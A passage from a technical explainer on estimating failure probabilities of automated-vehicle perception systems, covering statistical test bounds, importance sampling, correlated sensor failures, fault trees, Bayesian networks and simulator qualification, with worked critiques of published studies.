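| a′ = 1, b′ = 0 | 30 million |
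| a′ = 1, b′ = 20 million hours | 10 million |

The second row gives the same number as the 3/n rule. The first row uses a standard prior for when nothing is known about the rate, and Berk and colleagues adopt it for their calculations. They call it conservative because, before the test, it gives the sensor only about a 10⁻¹¹ chance of meeting the target. But that figure depends on the tiny number that has to stand in for b′ = 0, and the prior requires a third less driving than the classical method. With this prior, one error in the 19.2 million hours would double the upper limit to 2 × 10⁻⁷.

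The Bayesian result is easier to interpret, but without prior knowledge the calculation hardly reduces the work. For the 0.001 at 10 units, the shuttle's network would need about 1,900 clean scenes instead of 3,000. The large saving in the third row comes from the 20 million hours in the prior. If those hours come from the same network on the same roads, they are ordinary test results. If they come from an earlier network or a different town, using them means assuming that the two cases are alike, and the new test may be too short to show that this is wrong.

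### Covering the inside of the network

A random test may miss rare kinds of scene. A kind that makes up one demand in 1,000 has a 5 per cent chance of being absent from 3,000 random scenes. The 3/n bound already allows for this, but an assessor may still want evidence that the tests exercised the whole network.

Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023), in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, propose a method for this purpose. Their example is obstacle detection for freight trains that run without staff. The method has three steps:

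1. Analyse mathematically how the layers of the trained network transform images.
2. Use the result to divide all possible images into classes.
3. Test the network statistically on the basis of these classes, and calculate the probability of a remaining classification error together with an upper confidence limit.

If the probability is too high, the developers train the network further. Peleska and colleagues argue that tests must take the network's internal structure into account to justify a claim of comprehensive coverage.

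Their figures for the train as a whole also assume that the channels fail independently and that the train travels at no more than 120 kilometres per hour. The speed is limited because nobody has published reliable failure probabilities for camera-based detection at higher speeds. With three modules of two channels each, they calculate a hazard rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour.

Deriving classes from the network's structure doesn't establish how often each class occurs on a given line, so the estimate still needs an operational profile. The network may also process an image of a pedestrian in fog and an image of an empty foggy road almost identically. Both images could then belong to the same class, and a test that covered the class might contain only empty roads.

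### Drawing rare conditions more often

Random scenes from the shuttle's original town centre are an inefficient test, since only 36 out of 3,000 would have more than 10 units of fog. Importance sampling is a way of testing rare conditions more often than they occur and correcting for this afterwards. The engineers draw their scenes from a distribution q instead of the operational profile p, and weight each result by how much more or less likely the scene is on the road:

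P(N) ≈ (1/n) × Σ I(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

As before, I(xᵢ) is 1 if the network fails on scene xᵢ and 0 otherwise. Every scene on which the network can fail needs some chance of being drawn, or the estimate will leave it out.

The engineers might test 1,000 scenes in each of three bands of fog. Each band then makes up one third of the test, so the weight for each scene is its band's share of demands divided by one third.

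| Fog | Share of demands | Weight | Misses in 1,000 scenes | Contribution to P(N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 units | 98.8% | 2.964 | 1 | 0.0010 |
| 10 to 20 units | 0.4% | 0.012 | 290 | 0.0012 |
| Over 20 units | 0.8% | 0.024 | 1,000 | 0.0080 |

The sum is about 0.010, the correct value. Its standard error is about 0.0009, half of what 3,000 random scenes would give, so the engineers would need about 12,000 random scenes to get the same accuracy.

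The same test would be a poor choice for the lake town, where nearly all misses happen in clear air or thin fog. With 1,000 scenes in fog of up to 10 units and a miss rate of 0.00082, the network has a 44 per cent chance of missing nobody in that band. The estimate would then come only from thicker fog, which is extremely rare there, and would be hundreds of times too low despite more than 1,000 observed misses. Importance sampling works well only if q favours the conditions that cause most failures on the road, so the engineers need a good idea of these conditions before they start.

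### Estimating a failure rate under lidar noise

Choosing q by hand is infeasible when a test involves thousands of random numbers. *Ensuring Reliable Robot Task Performance through Probabilistic Rare-Event Verification and Synthesis* (Scher, Sadraddini and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulation in which a neural network controls a car merging into traffic. The car's lidar has 240 rays, and each ray receives random noise at each of 200 time steps, so each run uses 48,000 random numbers.

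Scher and colleagues warn that a badly chosen q can make an estimate less accurate than plain random sampling. They instead use multi-level splitting, in which each stage has a probability of about one half. Estimating a failure probability of 0.5 per cent therefore takes about eight stages.

A run counted as a failure if the car drove too slowly for more than five steps in a row or did not reach a minimum score, usually because of a collision. They compared their results with plain random sampling, known as Monte Carlo simulation, and did the same for a small aircraft that lands on a wire:

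| Simulated system | Splitting | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Car with lidar noise | 0.5% (13,449 runs) | 0.4% ± 0.05% (same number of runs) |
| Aircraft with an inaccurate starting position | 0.85% (8,880 runs) | 0.60% ± 0.08% (same number of runs) |
| Aircraft with noise in its controls | 0.026% (18,189 runs) | 0.13% ± 0.02% (50,000 runs) |

The results for the car agree fairly well. In the last row, which has the lowest of the three probabilities, splitting gave a fifth of the failure rate that random sampling gave. The random sampling estimate is more credible because it is based on about 65 failures. Underestimating a failure rate is dangerous. The paper's guaranteed error limits apply only to linear systems, and limits for systems like these remain future work.

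All the estimates also assume that engineers know the exact distribution of the noise. If the real lidar is noisier than modeled, or if its errors last for several steps, the calculated probability does not apply to the real car.

### Search results are not frequencies

Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the driving software of a commercial automated truck. In the simulation, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck, while noise shifts the position at which the truck perceives it. They compared random noise with two learning methods that look for noise likely to cause a collision:

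| Method | Runs | Share with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 2,000 | 0% |
| Adaptive stress testing, in which a program learns by trial and error to cause collisions | 300 | 94.6% |
| Diffusion-based sampling, in which a generative model learns from the most dangerous runs | 300 | 3.1% |

Only the first row can be used directly as evidence of a frequency. By the 3/n rule, the collision rate under this noise is below 0.0015 per run. The 94.6 per cent measures how well the search worked, since the program had learned to produce such collisions. To estimate a frequency from either search, engineers would have to weight each run by how likely it was under the noise model relative to the search. Warner and colleagues report no weighted estimate.

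Even a weighted estimate would not be the failure rate on the road, because the noise model uses the largest errors that a specification might permit instead of measurements from a real sensor. It also draws the error at each time step independently, whereas real position errors tend to persist. For example, a sensor might place a vehicle half a metre too far to the left for a whole second. Independent draws make such a sequence extremely unlikely, so the noise model might understate the most dangerous errors even though each error is large.

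The searches are useful for improving the truck. Of nine collisions from the diffusion method, four were unavoidable because the truck could not have braked hard enough at the end, and five were failures of the planning software. Warner and colleagues also grouped the noise from 300 collisions into three typical patterns, and each pattern caused collisions again when they replayed it in similar scenes. A safety engineer could count how often these patterns occur in real sensor logs, as a first step towards estimating a collision frequency.

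### When the tests resemble each other

The 3/n rule counts independent tests. If the 3,000 foggy scenes come from 30 mornings with 100 scenes each, scenes from the same morning share the light, the street and many of the people. Survey statisticians correct for such groups by dividing the number of tests by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the size of a group and ρ is the correlation between two results in it. With a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 10.9, so the 3,000 scenes are worth about 275 and the bound rises from 0.001 to 0.011. If the network either misses everyone on a given morning or nobody, there are effectively only 30 tests, and the bound is 0.1. A series without failures contains no information about ρ, so engineers have to estimate it from easier tests in which the network does fail, or collect scenes on many more days.

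Berk and colleagues count an unbroken run of errors as one event. They also divide the test hours according to the local weather. In their example, snow falls 5 per cent of the time, so 960,000 of the 19.2 million hours must take place in snow.

Independence between sensors has an even larger effect on the test effort. Berk and colleagues calculate it for three identical sensors that decide by majority vote, with a target of 10⁻⁷ errors per hour for the group:

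| Correlation between the sensors' errors | Error-free hours needed for each sensor |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40 |
| 0.0001 | 5,900 |
| 1 | 19.2 million |

The correlation is roughly the probability that a second sensor errs when the first one does. Forty hours is a short test, but the engineers also have to show that the correlation is low enough. To show that it is below 0.0001, they would have to observe about 30,000 errors in one sensor without a simultaneous error in another. At the error rate that the second row permits, the three sensors together make about one error in 1,000 hours, so this would take tens of millions of hours. Berk and colleagues expect that demonstrating a low correlation will need more driving than testing the individual sensors.

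### How far a simulator can replace the road

Simulation could supply 600,000 demands for the joint budget of both channels in a short time. The shuttle can also pass in the simulator and fail on the road, though, so

P(fails on the road) ≤ P(fails in the simulator) + P(passes in the simulator but fails on the road)

If 600,000 simulated demands produce no failures, the first term is limited to 0.000005. To limit the second, engineers have to recreate real situations in the simulator and compare the outcomes. If they compare 3,000 situations and find none where the shuttle fails on the road but not in the simulator, the second term can still be as high as 0.001, or 200 times the joint budget. Another million simulated runs would not lower that limit. A simulator that is deliberately harsher than the road makes such discrepancies less likely, but only for the conditions its developers have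 included.

ISO now has a specification for judging simulators, ISO/PAS 34506:2026. According to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, from 5 November 2026, it is the first international scheme for qualifying virtual test environments for automated vehicles. It covers three levels:

- the performance of the simulation environment
- the process by which its developers built it
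- the way in which engineers use it

The third level matters because a simulator may be good enough for one purpose but not another. A simulator that reproduces braking distances accurately may still render fog poorly, which would make it suitable for testing the shuttle's brakes but not its neural network.

Transport Canada paid for the research behind the specification. In an earlier study, *Investigating approaches for qualifying virtual testing platforms for automated vehicle certification*, Anctil, Khastgir and colleagues based their approach on the operational design domain and the objective of each test, and checked it with physical tests on a Canadian test track.

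Manufacturers can use a qualification under ISO/PAS 34506 to support an application under UN Regulation No. 185, the new rules for approving automated driving systems, but according to Highways News it doesn't replace the regulation's requirements. The parallel proposal for worldwide rules, UNECE's *ADS* (2026), likewise requires virtual, track and real-world tests, and monitoring once the vehicles are in service. A qualified simulator makes simulated results more credible, but the second term in the inequality above remains.

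### Evidence from before retraining

Retraining the network changes the failure indicator I(x), so the old tests apply to a network that is no longer in the shuttle. On a strict view, the count of clean tests goes back to zero. A fleet that needs five years to drive the 30 million hours and gets a new network every few months would then never reach them.

Most retraining probably does little harm, so discarding all the old evidence seems wasteful. A Bayesian analyst could count each old test as a fraction of a new one. If the requirement is 3,000 clean scenes, and the old network's 3,000 count half, the new network needs only 1,500 more. But the analyst has to choose the fraction by judgement, because no formula gives it.

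A large increase in the failure probability takes far fewer scenes to detect than a small one. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that retraining has created a weakness that makes the network miss one pedestrian in ten. This possibility alone adds 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 to the expected failure probability, nearly half of the network's budget. A short test can largely rule it out, since 30 scenes without a miss show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 0.1. Detecting an increase from 0.0005 to 0.002 takes thousands of scenes.

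If the engineers kept the recorded scenes, they can easily test the new network on all of them. But once a network has been trained on scenes that its predecessor failed, passing those scenes is no longer evidence of how it handles unfamiliar ones. Repeated attempts weaken the evidence even when every test uses fresh scenes. If ten successive networks each have a failure rate of exactly 0.001, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one of them gets through a test of 3,000 scenes without a failure. An assessor should therefore ask how many versions failed before the one that passed.

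### What a fleet's crashes reveal

Data from vehicles in service avoid the simulator problem and include threats nobody listed. If a fleet of shuttles drove for 30 million hours without hitting a pedestrian because a shuttle failed to brake, the manufacturer could claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate of such collisions is below 10⁻⁷ per hour. The claim would apply only to the same mix of routes and weather, and only if operators kept the shuttles in the depot in the same fog conditions.

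It would not determine P(N), because very different combinations of channels lead to the same crash rate. If the channels fail independently:

| Camera channel fails | Radar channel fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0022 | 0.0022 | 0.000005 |
| 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.000005 |
| 0.05 | 0.0001 | 0.000005 |

A manufacturer who took the good record as proof of a good network might fit a cheaper radar. In the third case, a radar with a failure probability of 0.02 would raise the probability of both channels failing by a factor of 200, to 0.001.

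A fleet can also record failures to brake that don't end in a crash. If the shuttle meets two demands an hour, and one in 200 would end in a collision without braking, there are 200 failures to brake for every crash. Counting all of them would cut the driving needed to support the same claim from 30 million hours to 150,000, provided the shuttle is as reliable on critical demands as on the others. The operator would again need roadside cameras or another independent record.

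To estimate the network's failure probability, the operator has to log each channel separately. In 20,000 demands, the radar channel detects about 19,600 pedestrians, and the network misses about 196 of them if its failure probability is 0.01. That is enough data to estimate that P(N) is between about 0.0086 and 0.0114 without any crashes, as long as someone checks that the radar detections were correct. The estimate leaves out the pedestrians whom both channels missed, so it will be too low if heavy rain or another common cause affects the camera and the radar together.

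## Combining the probabilities in the tree

Suppose the shuttle's manufacturer improves both channels until each fails on only 0.001 of demands, counting failures caused by broken parts. If they fail independently, both fail on 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001 of demands. This is a fifth of the 0.000005 that the manufacturer allows for "neither channel reports the pedestrian". The brakes and the braking software are allowed to contribute up to another 0.000005, so the top event has a probability of at most 0.000006 per demand. At 0.01 critical demands an hour, there are at most 6 × 10⁻⁸ collisions per hour, which meets the target of 10⁻⁷.

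Now suppose that 1 per cent of demands occur in bad weather, and that half of each channel's failures happen then. Each channel still fails on 0.001 of demands on average, and the two channels still fail independently within each kind of weather.

| | Bad weather | Other weather |
|---|---|---|
| Share of demands | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Each channel fails | 0.0005 / 0.01 = 0.05 | 0.0005 / 0.99 = 0.000505 |
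| Both fail in this weather | 0.05² = 0.0025 | 0.000505² = 0.000000255 |
| Contribution to the total | 0.000025 | 0.00000025 |

Both channels now fail together on about 0.000025 of demands, which is 25 times the simple product of their failure probabilities and five times the budget. The probability of the top event rises to 0.00003 per demand, or 3 × 10⁻⁷ collisions per hour, which is three times the target.

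Testing each channel separately on a representative mix of demands would not reveal the problem, because each channel's average failure rate is the same as before. Although the correlation between the two failures is only 0.024, the radar channel fails on about 2.5 per cent of the demands on which the camera channel fails, when it is needed most, compared with its average of 0.1 per cent. This is because half of the camera channel's failures occur in bad weather, when the radar channel fails 5 per cent of the time.

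If a share s of each channel's failures falls in weather that occurs on a share w of demands, the analyst has to multiply the simple product by

s² / w + (1 − s)² / (1 − w)

This factor is 1 if the weather makes no difference (s = w). It is 25 if s = 0.5 and w = 0.01. The shuttle's budget allows a factor of up to 5, which corresponds to about 21 per cent of the failures occurring in bad weather.

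### Splitting the tree or adding a common cause

The analyst can correct the tree by drawing the branch for the two channels once for each kind of weather, with the weather as the condition of an INHIBIT gate. The table above shows the calculation for such a tree. In a town where 5 per cent of demands come in bad weather, both channels fail on 0.05 × 0.0025 = 0.000125 of demands, which is 25 times the budget.

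Another option is to add a basic event that disables both channels at once. In the beta-factor model, which reliability engineers often use for hardware, a share β of each channel's failures has a common cause:

P(both fail) = β × p + ((1 − β) × p)²

For p = 0.001, a β of 0.024 gives the correct probability of 0.000025. Using β keeps the tree small, but someone has to estimate it, and its value depends on the route. In the town with more bad weather, β would be about 0.04.

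Splitting the tree into classes can still underestimate joint failures if conditions vary within a class. Suppose half of the bad weather is fog, in which each channel fails on 10 per cent of demands, and the other half is drizzle, in which neither fails. Each channel still fails on 5 per cent of demands in bad weather, but both now fail together on 0.005 × 0.1² = 0.00005 of all demands, twice the earlier figure. Conditions other than weather can also affect both channels. For example, a parked van can hide a child from both the camera and the radar. If this prevents both channels from detecting the child in time on one demand in 200,000, it uses up the whole budget.

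The split tree also helps the manufacturer choose a remedy. To solve the problem by keeping the shuttle in the depot, the manufacturer would have to remove about four fifths of the demands in bad weather. A radar channel that fails on 0.001 of demands in all weather would solve it without restricting when the shuttle runs. Both channels would then fail together on 0.001 × 0.001 of demands, even if the camera channel remained as sensitive to the weather. So a second channel with different weaknesses can help more than one with a lower failure rate.

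### Six channels on a freight train

The independence assumption matters far more when a design has more than two channels. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) calculate a hazard rate for a driverless freight train that detects obstacles using only cameras. They set the limit at 10⁻⁷ per hour (safety integrity level 3) because a freight train endangers fewer people than a passenger train.

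The design has two levels:

- Each module contains two channels with separate cameras, processors and power supplies. One channel uses a neural network and the other conventional image processing. The module reports an obstacle if either channel does.
- Three such modules, each with different software and training, report to a voter. The train brakes unless all three agree that the track is clear.

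The train therefore overlooks an obstacle only if all six channels miss it, apart from faults in the sensors and voters, which play no significant role. Gleirscher and colleagues assume that each channel misses 4 per cent of obstacles. They had no measurements from such a train, but took from published reports that neither kind of channel would currently get below 2 per cent. The calculation is then short:

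- One module misses an obstacle with probability 0.04² = 0.0016.
- All three miss it with probability 0.0016³ ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁹.
- With two obstacles or degraded images a day, the hazard rate is 2/24 × 4 × 10⁻⁹ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

This is almost 300 times better than the limit. A single module would have a rate of about 0.00013 per hour. (The paper gives 0.00006, which doesn't fit its own formula.)

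The low hazard rate comes mostly from multiplying the six channels' miss probabilities, none of them very low, and this is correct only if the channels are independent. If all six channels miss one kind of obstacle, and one obstacle in 830,000 is of that kind, these obstacles alone bring the train's hazard rate to the limit. Suppose, as with the shuttle, that half of each channel's misses happen in bad weather, which here accounts for 5 per cent of the obstacles. Each channel then misses 40 per cent of the obstacles in bad weather. All six miss an obstacle with probability 0.05 × 0.4⁶ ≈ 0.0002, so the hazard rate is about 0.000017 per hour, which is 170 times the limit and 50,000 times the published result.

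Gleirscher and colleagues recognise fog, snow and sandstorms as a common cause. They expect at least one of the two channels in a module to detect such weather, for instance because successive images show no discernible shapes, and the train then makes an emergency stop. Such detection is plausible when fog hides everything, but less so in thinner fog, where the cameras can still pick up the rails but not a person further along them.

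For all other conditions, they propose using an algorithm to identify the pixels that were essential to each channel's decision, then a chi-squared test to check whether the two sets of pixels are related. They report no results from this test. Even if the sets were unrelated, the channels might not fail independently, because they can rely on different pixels and still both miss a person in dark clothes at dusk. A more direct test would count how often one channel misses an obstacle that the other has already missed. This is practical for two channels with a miss rate of 4 per cent, because testing the first on 10,000 obstacles would produce about 400 misses to check against the second.

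The model also contains only obstacles and degraded images, so it can't be used to estimate how often a system in which any of six channels can stop the train would stop it on a clear track.

### A monitor for unfamiliar images

Yuhas and Easwaran (2023), in *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems*, calculate both sides of this trade-off. Their car has a neural network that detects obstacles and a monitor that recognises images unlike those in the training data. It brakes if the network reports an obstacle or the monitor reports an unfamiliar image. This leads to two fault trees:

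- The car fails to brake for an obstacle if the network misses it or finishes too late AND the monitor raises no alarm in time.
- The car brakes needlessly if there is no obstacle AND either the network reports one OR the monitor raises an alarm.

The monitor can be right about an unfamiliar image and still cause needless braking, because the road may be empty.

To compare designs, Yuhas and Easwaran add the probabilities of missed braking and needless braking, weighted 3 to 1. They chose these weights themselves, reasoning that missed braking can cause a head-on collision and needless braking a rear-end one. The probabilities come from measurements on 50,000 images of simulated city drives with ten levels of digitally added rain. Any image with more than 10 per cent rain counts as unfamiliar.

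The best design without a monitor had a risk score of 0.6337, and the best one with a monitor had a score of 0.2104, a reduction of two thirds. The 42.3 per cent in the paper is the difference between the two scores. Most of the remaining score came from needless braking. With the weights above, this means the car would have braked needlessly on 11 to 21 per cent of the images. Eight in ten images had more rain than the limit, so the rate on an ordinary road should be lower, but even a rate close to this would make a car unsellable.

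The shuttle's original network misses 0.01 of pedestrians, mostly in dense fog, so a monitor would help. If the monitor recognised dense fog on 95 per cent of the demands on which it occurs, the shuttle would miss only 0.008 × 0.05 + 0.992 × 0.002 ≈ 0.0024 of pedestrians. But it would also stop in nearly every dense fog, whether or not pedestrians were present, and so provide almost no service in those conditions.

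Yuhas and Easwaran assume that the monitor's alarms and the network's errors are independent as long as both finish in time, because they trained the two separately. For the shuttle, this assumption would hide nearly all of the monitor's benefit. The monitor raises an alarm on 0.76 per cent of demands, so if its alarms were unrelated to the network's errors, it would prevent only 0.76 per cent of the misses, and the failure probability would fall from 0.01 to 0.0099. Shared weather makes a second detector less useful, but a monitor works only because the weather that causes misses also triggers alarms.

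### Bayesian networks for shared conditions

An analyst can split a tree by hand for two kinds of weather, but five conditions with three levels each would require 243 versions. A Bayesian network, the kind of diagram that Werling and colleagues drew for road conditions, does this bookkeeping. Every quantity has a table with the probabilities of its states for each combination of states of its parents, the quantities from which its arrows come. The probability of any complete combination is the product of the matching entries. For the shuttle, with W for the weather, C for the camera channel and R for the radar channel:

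P(W, C, R) = P(W) × P(C given W) × P(R given W)

Adding up the cases in which both channels fail gives 0.000025 again. An AND gate becomes a table that contains only zeros and ones.

The operator can also calculate how likely bad weather was, given a failure. If the operator learns that neither channel reported a pedestrian, the probability that the weather was bad is 0.000025 / 0.00002525, or 99 per cent. If the operator knows only that the camera channel failed, the probability is 50 per cent.

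Converting a fault tree into a Bayesian network improves it only if the analyst also adds arrows for dependencies that the tree omits. In *Advancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Dai and Kantarci (2025) convert a collision fault tree with 29 basic events. They randomly divide a total failure rate of 100 per billion hours, which corresponds to the hardware target for ASIL B, among these events. Both the tree and the network give a collision probability of 0.001 over 10,000 hours. Dai and Kantarci regard this agreement as confirmation, but a network with the same gates and inputs as the tree should give the same result.

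The paper concludes that perception contributes most to the risk, with 46.06 of the 100 failures. In its tree, 18 of the 29 events can cause a collision on their own, and eight of these belong to perception. All 18 have similar rates, so perception's share of the failures depends on how many events it was divided into. Dividing the braking system into more events would have made braking look more dangerous. Weather is also a separate event, with about 4.5 failures per billion hours, instead of a condition that affects the sensors. A designer could use these rates as targets, but they aren't evidence of how often any vehicle fails.

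Dai (2025), in *Bayesian Validation Based Fault Tree Analysis for Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, adds such arrows in a second example, about failures to detect objects. The probability that the detector misses an object depends on the weather (sunny, cloudy, rainy or foggy) and on how much of the object is hidden. Some of the probabilities come from running a lidar detector on the KITTI driving dataset, and others come from the literature or expert judgement.

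Given that detection has failed, the probability of a hidden object rises from 49.5 to 58.7 per cent, and that of adverse weather from 37.8 to 45.8 per cent. Dai calls these two the most significant contributors. Their probabilities are highest after a failure partly because they were highest before it. By Bayes' theorem, dividing a condition's probability after a failure by its probability before gives how much more likely a failure is under that condition than on average. This ratio is only 1.19 for a hidden object, compared with 1.33 for limitations of the software that combines the sensors.

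The same theorem also gives a check on the inputs. In the fault tree, a hidden object is enough to make detection fail. If that also holds in the network, the overall probability of failure is 0.495 / 0.587, or 84 per cent. A vehicle could not drive with a detector that fails this often, so the figures can at best rank the causes.

### Traffic density as a shared cause

*Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies* (Adee, 2023) comes closest to filling a Bayesian network with measurements. The test car had four lidars on its roof and a neural network that detected other cars. Experts drew the Bayesian network's arrows, for example from reflections and hidden objects to missed detections, and from wet roads to reflections. The probabilities are relative frequencies from labelled drives, mostly on European motorways. Adee divided the car's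 surroundings into cells of 20 by 10 metres and calculated separate probability tables for each cell, because a miss close to the car is more dangerous than one far away.

The method also looks for conditions that the experts forgot:

1. Learn the probabilities from 80 per cent of the data.
2. In the remaining data, find observations that are among the least likely 5 per cent according to the network.
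3. Pick out scenes that contain more of these observations than chance would explain.
4. Show the scenes to experts, who suggest what else might have caused the misses.
5. Add the suggested condition to the network and check whether the number of unexplained scenes falls.

The experts suggested traffic density. Adding it as a cause of missed detections reduced the number of unexplained scenes by about 25 per cent, and adding it as a cause of hidden cars reduced that number by about 50 per cent. Traffic density is therefore a common cause that was missing from the first model. This is perhaps the most useful result for a fault tree, since the usual procedure has no way to detect a missing common cause.

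The data were too limited to assess other conditions. The influence of road type remained unclear because 199,645 data points came from motorways and only 863 from towns. Rain increased the miss rate only slightly, probably because the drives included only light rain.

Once traffic density is in the network, there are two ways to describe the effect of hiding a car. In one cell, the detector missed 79 per cent of the largely hidden cars. This is an ordinary conditional probability, which reflects the traffic in which cars happened to be hidden. If cars were hidden regardless of the traffic, the miss rate would be 95 per cent. Adee warns that an engineer with a limit of 80 per cent would wrongly have accepted the first figure. Whether that would be a mistake depends on what the engineer wants to estimate. The engineer needs the 79 per cent to estimate how often misses occur on the same roads,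 and the 95 per cent to predict what happens if something other than traffic starts to hide the cars, such as a new row of trees.

*Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze and colleagues, 2025) uses an invented example to show how an engineer can mistake a correlation for a cause. The camera in the example performs better in bright scenes because they are mostly sunny, and sunshine helps it. An engineer who noticed only the link with brightness might brighten every image, but this raises the miss rate from 5.5 to 5.66 per cent. Shifting the images towards medium brightness lowers it to 5.39 per cent.

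In their main example, Gansch and colleagues compare a fault tree with a causal Bayesian network, where each arrow runs from a cause to its effect. Two sensors look for the same object. In the tree, hidden and small objects affect only the first sensor, and dense traffic and distance affect only the second. In the network, dense traffic also hides objects from the first sensor, so the two sensors' failures share a cause. They made up these probabilities too, but consider them close to those of a possible real system.

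Traffic density, the shared cause, barely raises the probability that both sensors miss the object. According to the paper's tables, that probability is 0.000193, only 6 per cent more than the product of the sensors' average miss rates. The second sensor's miss rate rises from 0.3 per cent in light traffic to 2.5 per cent in dense traffic, but the first sensor's rises only from 1.4 to 1.6 per cent. A common cause makes joint failure substantially more likely only if both channels react strongly to it, as in the shuttle's case, where both fail about 100 times as often in bad weather as in other weather.

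The choice of model has a larger effect on the ranking of causes. One common measure, the risk reduction worth, is the probability of the top event divided by its probability if a given cause never occurs. For dense traffic, it is infinite in the fault tree, because the second sensor can fail only in dense traffic. In the network it is 3.59, because that sensor also misses some objects in light traffic. An engineer who relied on the tree might expect a car that avoids dense traffic to have no joint misses.

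### Failure rates from the literature

Analysts without measurements often take failure rates from earlier publications. *Components and their failure rates in autonomous driving* (Richter, Puig Walz et al., 2023) traces some of these figures to their origins. An earlier fault tree for automated vehicles took its failure probability for radar from a 1954 publication, and its figures for lidar and camera from a source where the values are described as arbitrary.

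Richter and colleagues did not test any components themselves. They derived new rates from published results and public statistics, and several of these would also be out of place in a fault tree:

- They estimate the rate for pedestrians at about 10⁻⁶ per hour, from the number of pedestrians whom American drivers killed or injured. This is the frequency of an accident, so it could serve as a target for a top event but not as an input.
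- They estimate the rate for object detection at 0.002 per hour, from 708 occasions on which a test driver or the vehicle ended automated driving in California. The drivers may have intervened when nothing was wrong, and they may not have noticed every error.
- Their rates for brakes come from German vehicle inspections. In cars up to three years old, inspectors found 6 × 10⁻⁷ defects per hour of the car's life. These are real counts, but a brake with a defect may still work.

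Richter and colleagues also convert one rate incorrectly. A pedestrian detector with lidar and camera was right on 99.16 per cent of 8,000 images, which cover 267 seconds. They treat the remaining 0.84 per cent as the probability of one failure in those 267 seconds and arrive at 0.114 failures per hour. But 0.84 per cent of 8,000 images is 67 wrong images in less than five minutes, or about 900 per hour. Neither number is the probability that the detector fails on a demand, which depends on how the wrong images are distributed.

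An analyst who borrows a failure rate should check which events it counts, over what period and in what conditions. If this is unknown, it is more honest to leave the value open and calculate the largest one that stays within the budget than to enter a number with three significant digits.

### Histograms in place of single numbers

Edge Case Research's *Quantitative fault tree analysis (qFTA) for autonomous systems* (2024), a set of conference slides, proposes another way of dealing with uncertain inputs. The company considers single failure probabilities adequate for hardware but not for software or machine learning. Its procedure replaces them with histograms:

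1. Collect data from simulations and real drives for each basic event, and record how much time passes between failures.
2. Turn the results into a histogram for each event.
3. Draw one value at random from each histogram and calculate the tree with these values.
4. Repeat this many times. The results form a histogram for the top event and for every event in between.

The manufacturer can then see how much the failure probability varies, instead of only its average.

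A histogram alone does not account for common causes. The histogram for each of the shuttle's channels would have a tall bar at 0.000505, for 99 per cent of the demands, and a short one at 0.05, for the other 1 per cent. If the computer draws the two channels' values separately, then when it draws the bad-weather value for the camera, it usually draws the good-weather value for the radar. The average probability that both fail is then 0.000001, the same as with single numbers. The average comes to 0.000025 only if the computer first draws the weather and then uses both channels' values for that weather.

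The spread can also have two meanings. A channel's failure probability may vary from day to day with the weather, or it may be constant but known only within wide confidence bounds because few tests were run. More testing narrows the second kind of spread but not the first. An analyst who puts both in one histogram can't tell whether the shuttle needs more tests or a better radar.

Edge Case Research compares simulated with real histograms by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another:

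D = Σ Pᵢ × ln(Pᵢ / Qᵢ)

Here Pᵢ and Qᵢ are the shares of the two histograms in bar i. After the launch, the company would use the same measure to check whether the conditions on the road still match those in the operational design domain.

The slides list several gaps. The method depends on the quality of the fault trees, which may omit unknown triggering conditions. The time between failures is only one possible basis for a histogram. There is also no clear rule for how small D has to be. The shuttle example shows why such a rule would be hard to find. If bad weather occurs on 1 per cent of real demands but only 0.5 per cent of simulated ones, D is 0.002, and the simulation underestimates the joint failures by half. If real demands are 60 per cent sunny and 40 per cent cloudy while the simulation has equal shares, D is 0.02, ten times as high, but the difference may not affect safety.

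### Interactions and recovery

Critics object that even a fault tree with correct probabilities leaves out how components influence each other and how a vehicle can recover from an error or make it worse.

In Yuhas and Easwaran's braking system, the network and the monitor share one small processor, so they interact in a way that no gate would show. To make room for the monitor, the best design reduced the network's images from 192 by 192 to 160 by 160 pixels. At five images per second instead of four, Yuhas and Easwaran found no design that stayed within the processor's workload limit. Adding the monitor to the tree therefore changed the network's failure probability. Multiplying the network's old probability by the monitor's would give the risk of a system that doesn't fit on the processor.

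The shuttle's tree leaves out recovery because it treats a late detection as a missed one. If the shuttle first detects the pedestrian at 6.7 metres, it is a metre too close to stop on a dry road. But it still brakes, so it reaches the pedestrian's position at about 14 kilometres per hour instead of 20, and the pedestrian may have stepped aside by then.

Engineers can examine both effects by injecting errors. They run the whole vehicle in a simulator, suppress or falsify the output of its perception on purpose, and record which errors end in a collision. Czarnecki and Kuwajima did this to check their error-sequence trees. The share of runs with a collision can then go into the calculation:

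P(collision) = Σ P(error) × P(collision given the error)

Suppose the shuttle's engineers inject three kinds of error and get these results:

| Error | Probability per demand | Runs with a collision | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither channel ever reports the pedestrian | 0.000005 | 100% | 0.000005 |
| The first report comes up to half a second late | 0.00002 | 20% | 0.000004 |
| Both reports drop out briefly after braking has begun | 0.0001 | 5% | 0.000005 |

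The first two errors make up the 0.000025 from the split tree, and recovery reduces their contribution to 0.000009. The third error is an interaction in which the pedestrian disappears from the output, the braking software releases the brakes, and the shuttle speeds up again. The tree doesn't include it, because both channels reported the pedestrian in time. Including it brings the total to 0.000014, so the original tree is still too cautious here. If the brief dropouts were three times as common, the total would be 0.000024, and the two mistakes would almost cancel out.

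Error injection supplies only the third column of this table. Engineers still have to get the second column from tests and from data on the route, and the injected errors have to last as long as real ones. As with weather conditions, engineers also have to test errors in combination, because a half-second delay and an error in the shuttle's measured speed may each be harmless alone but harmful together.
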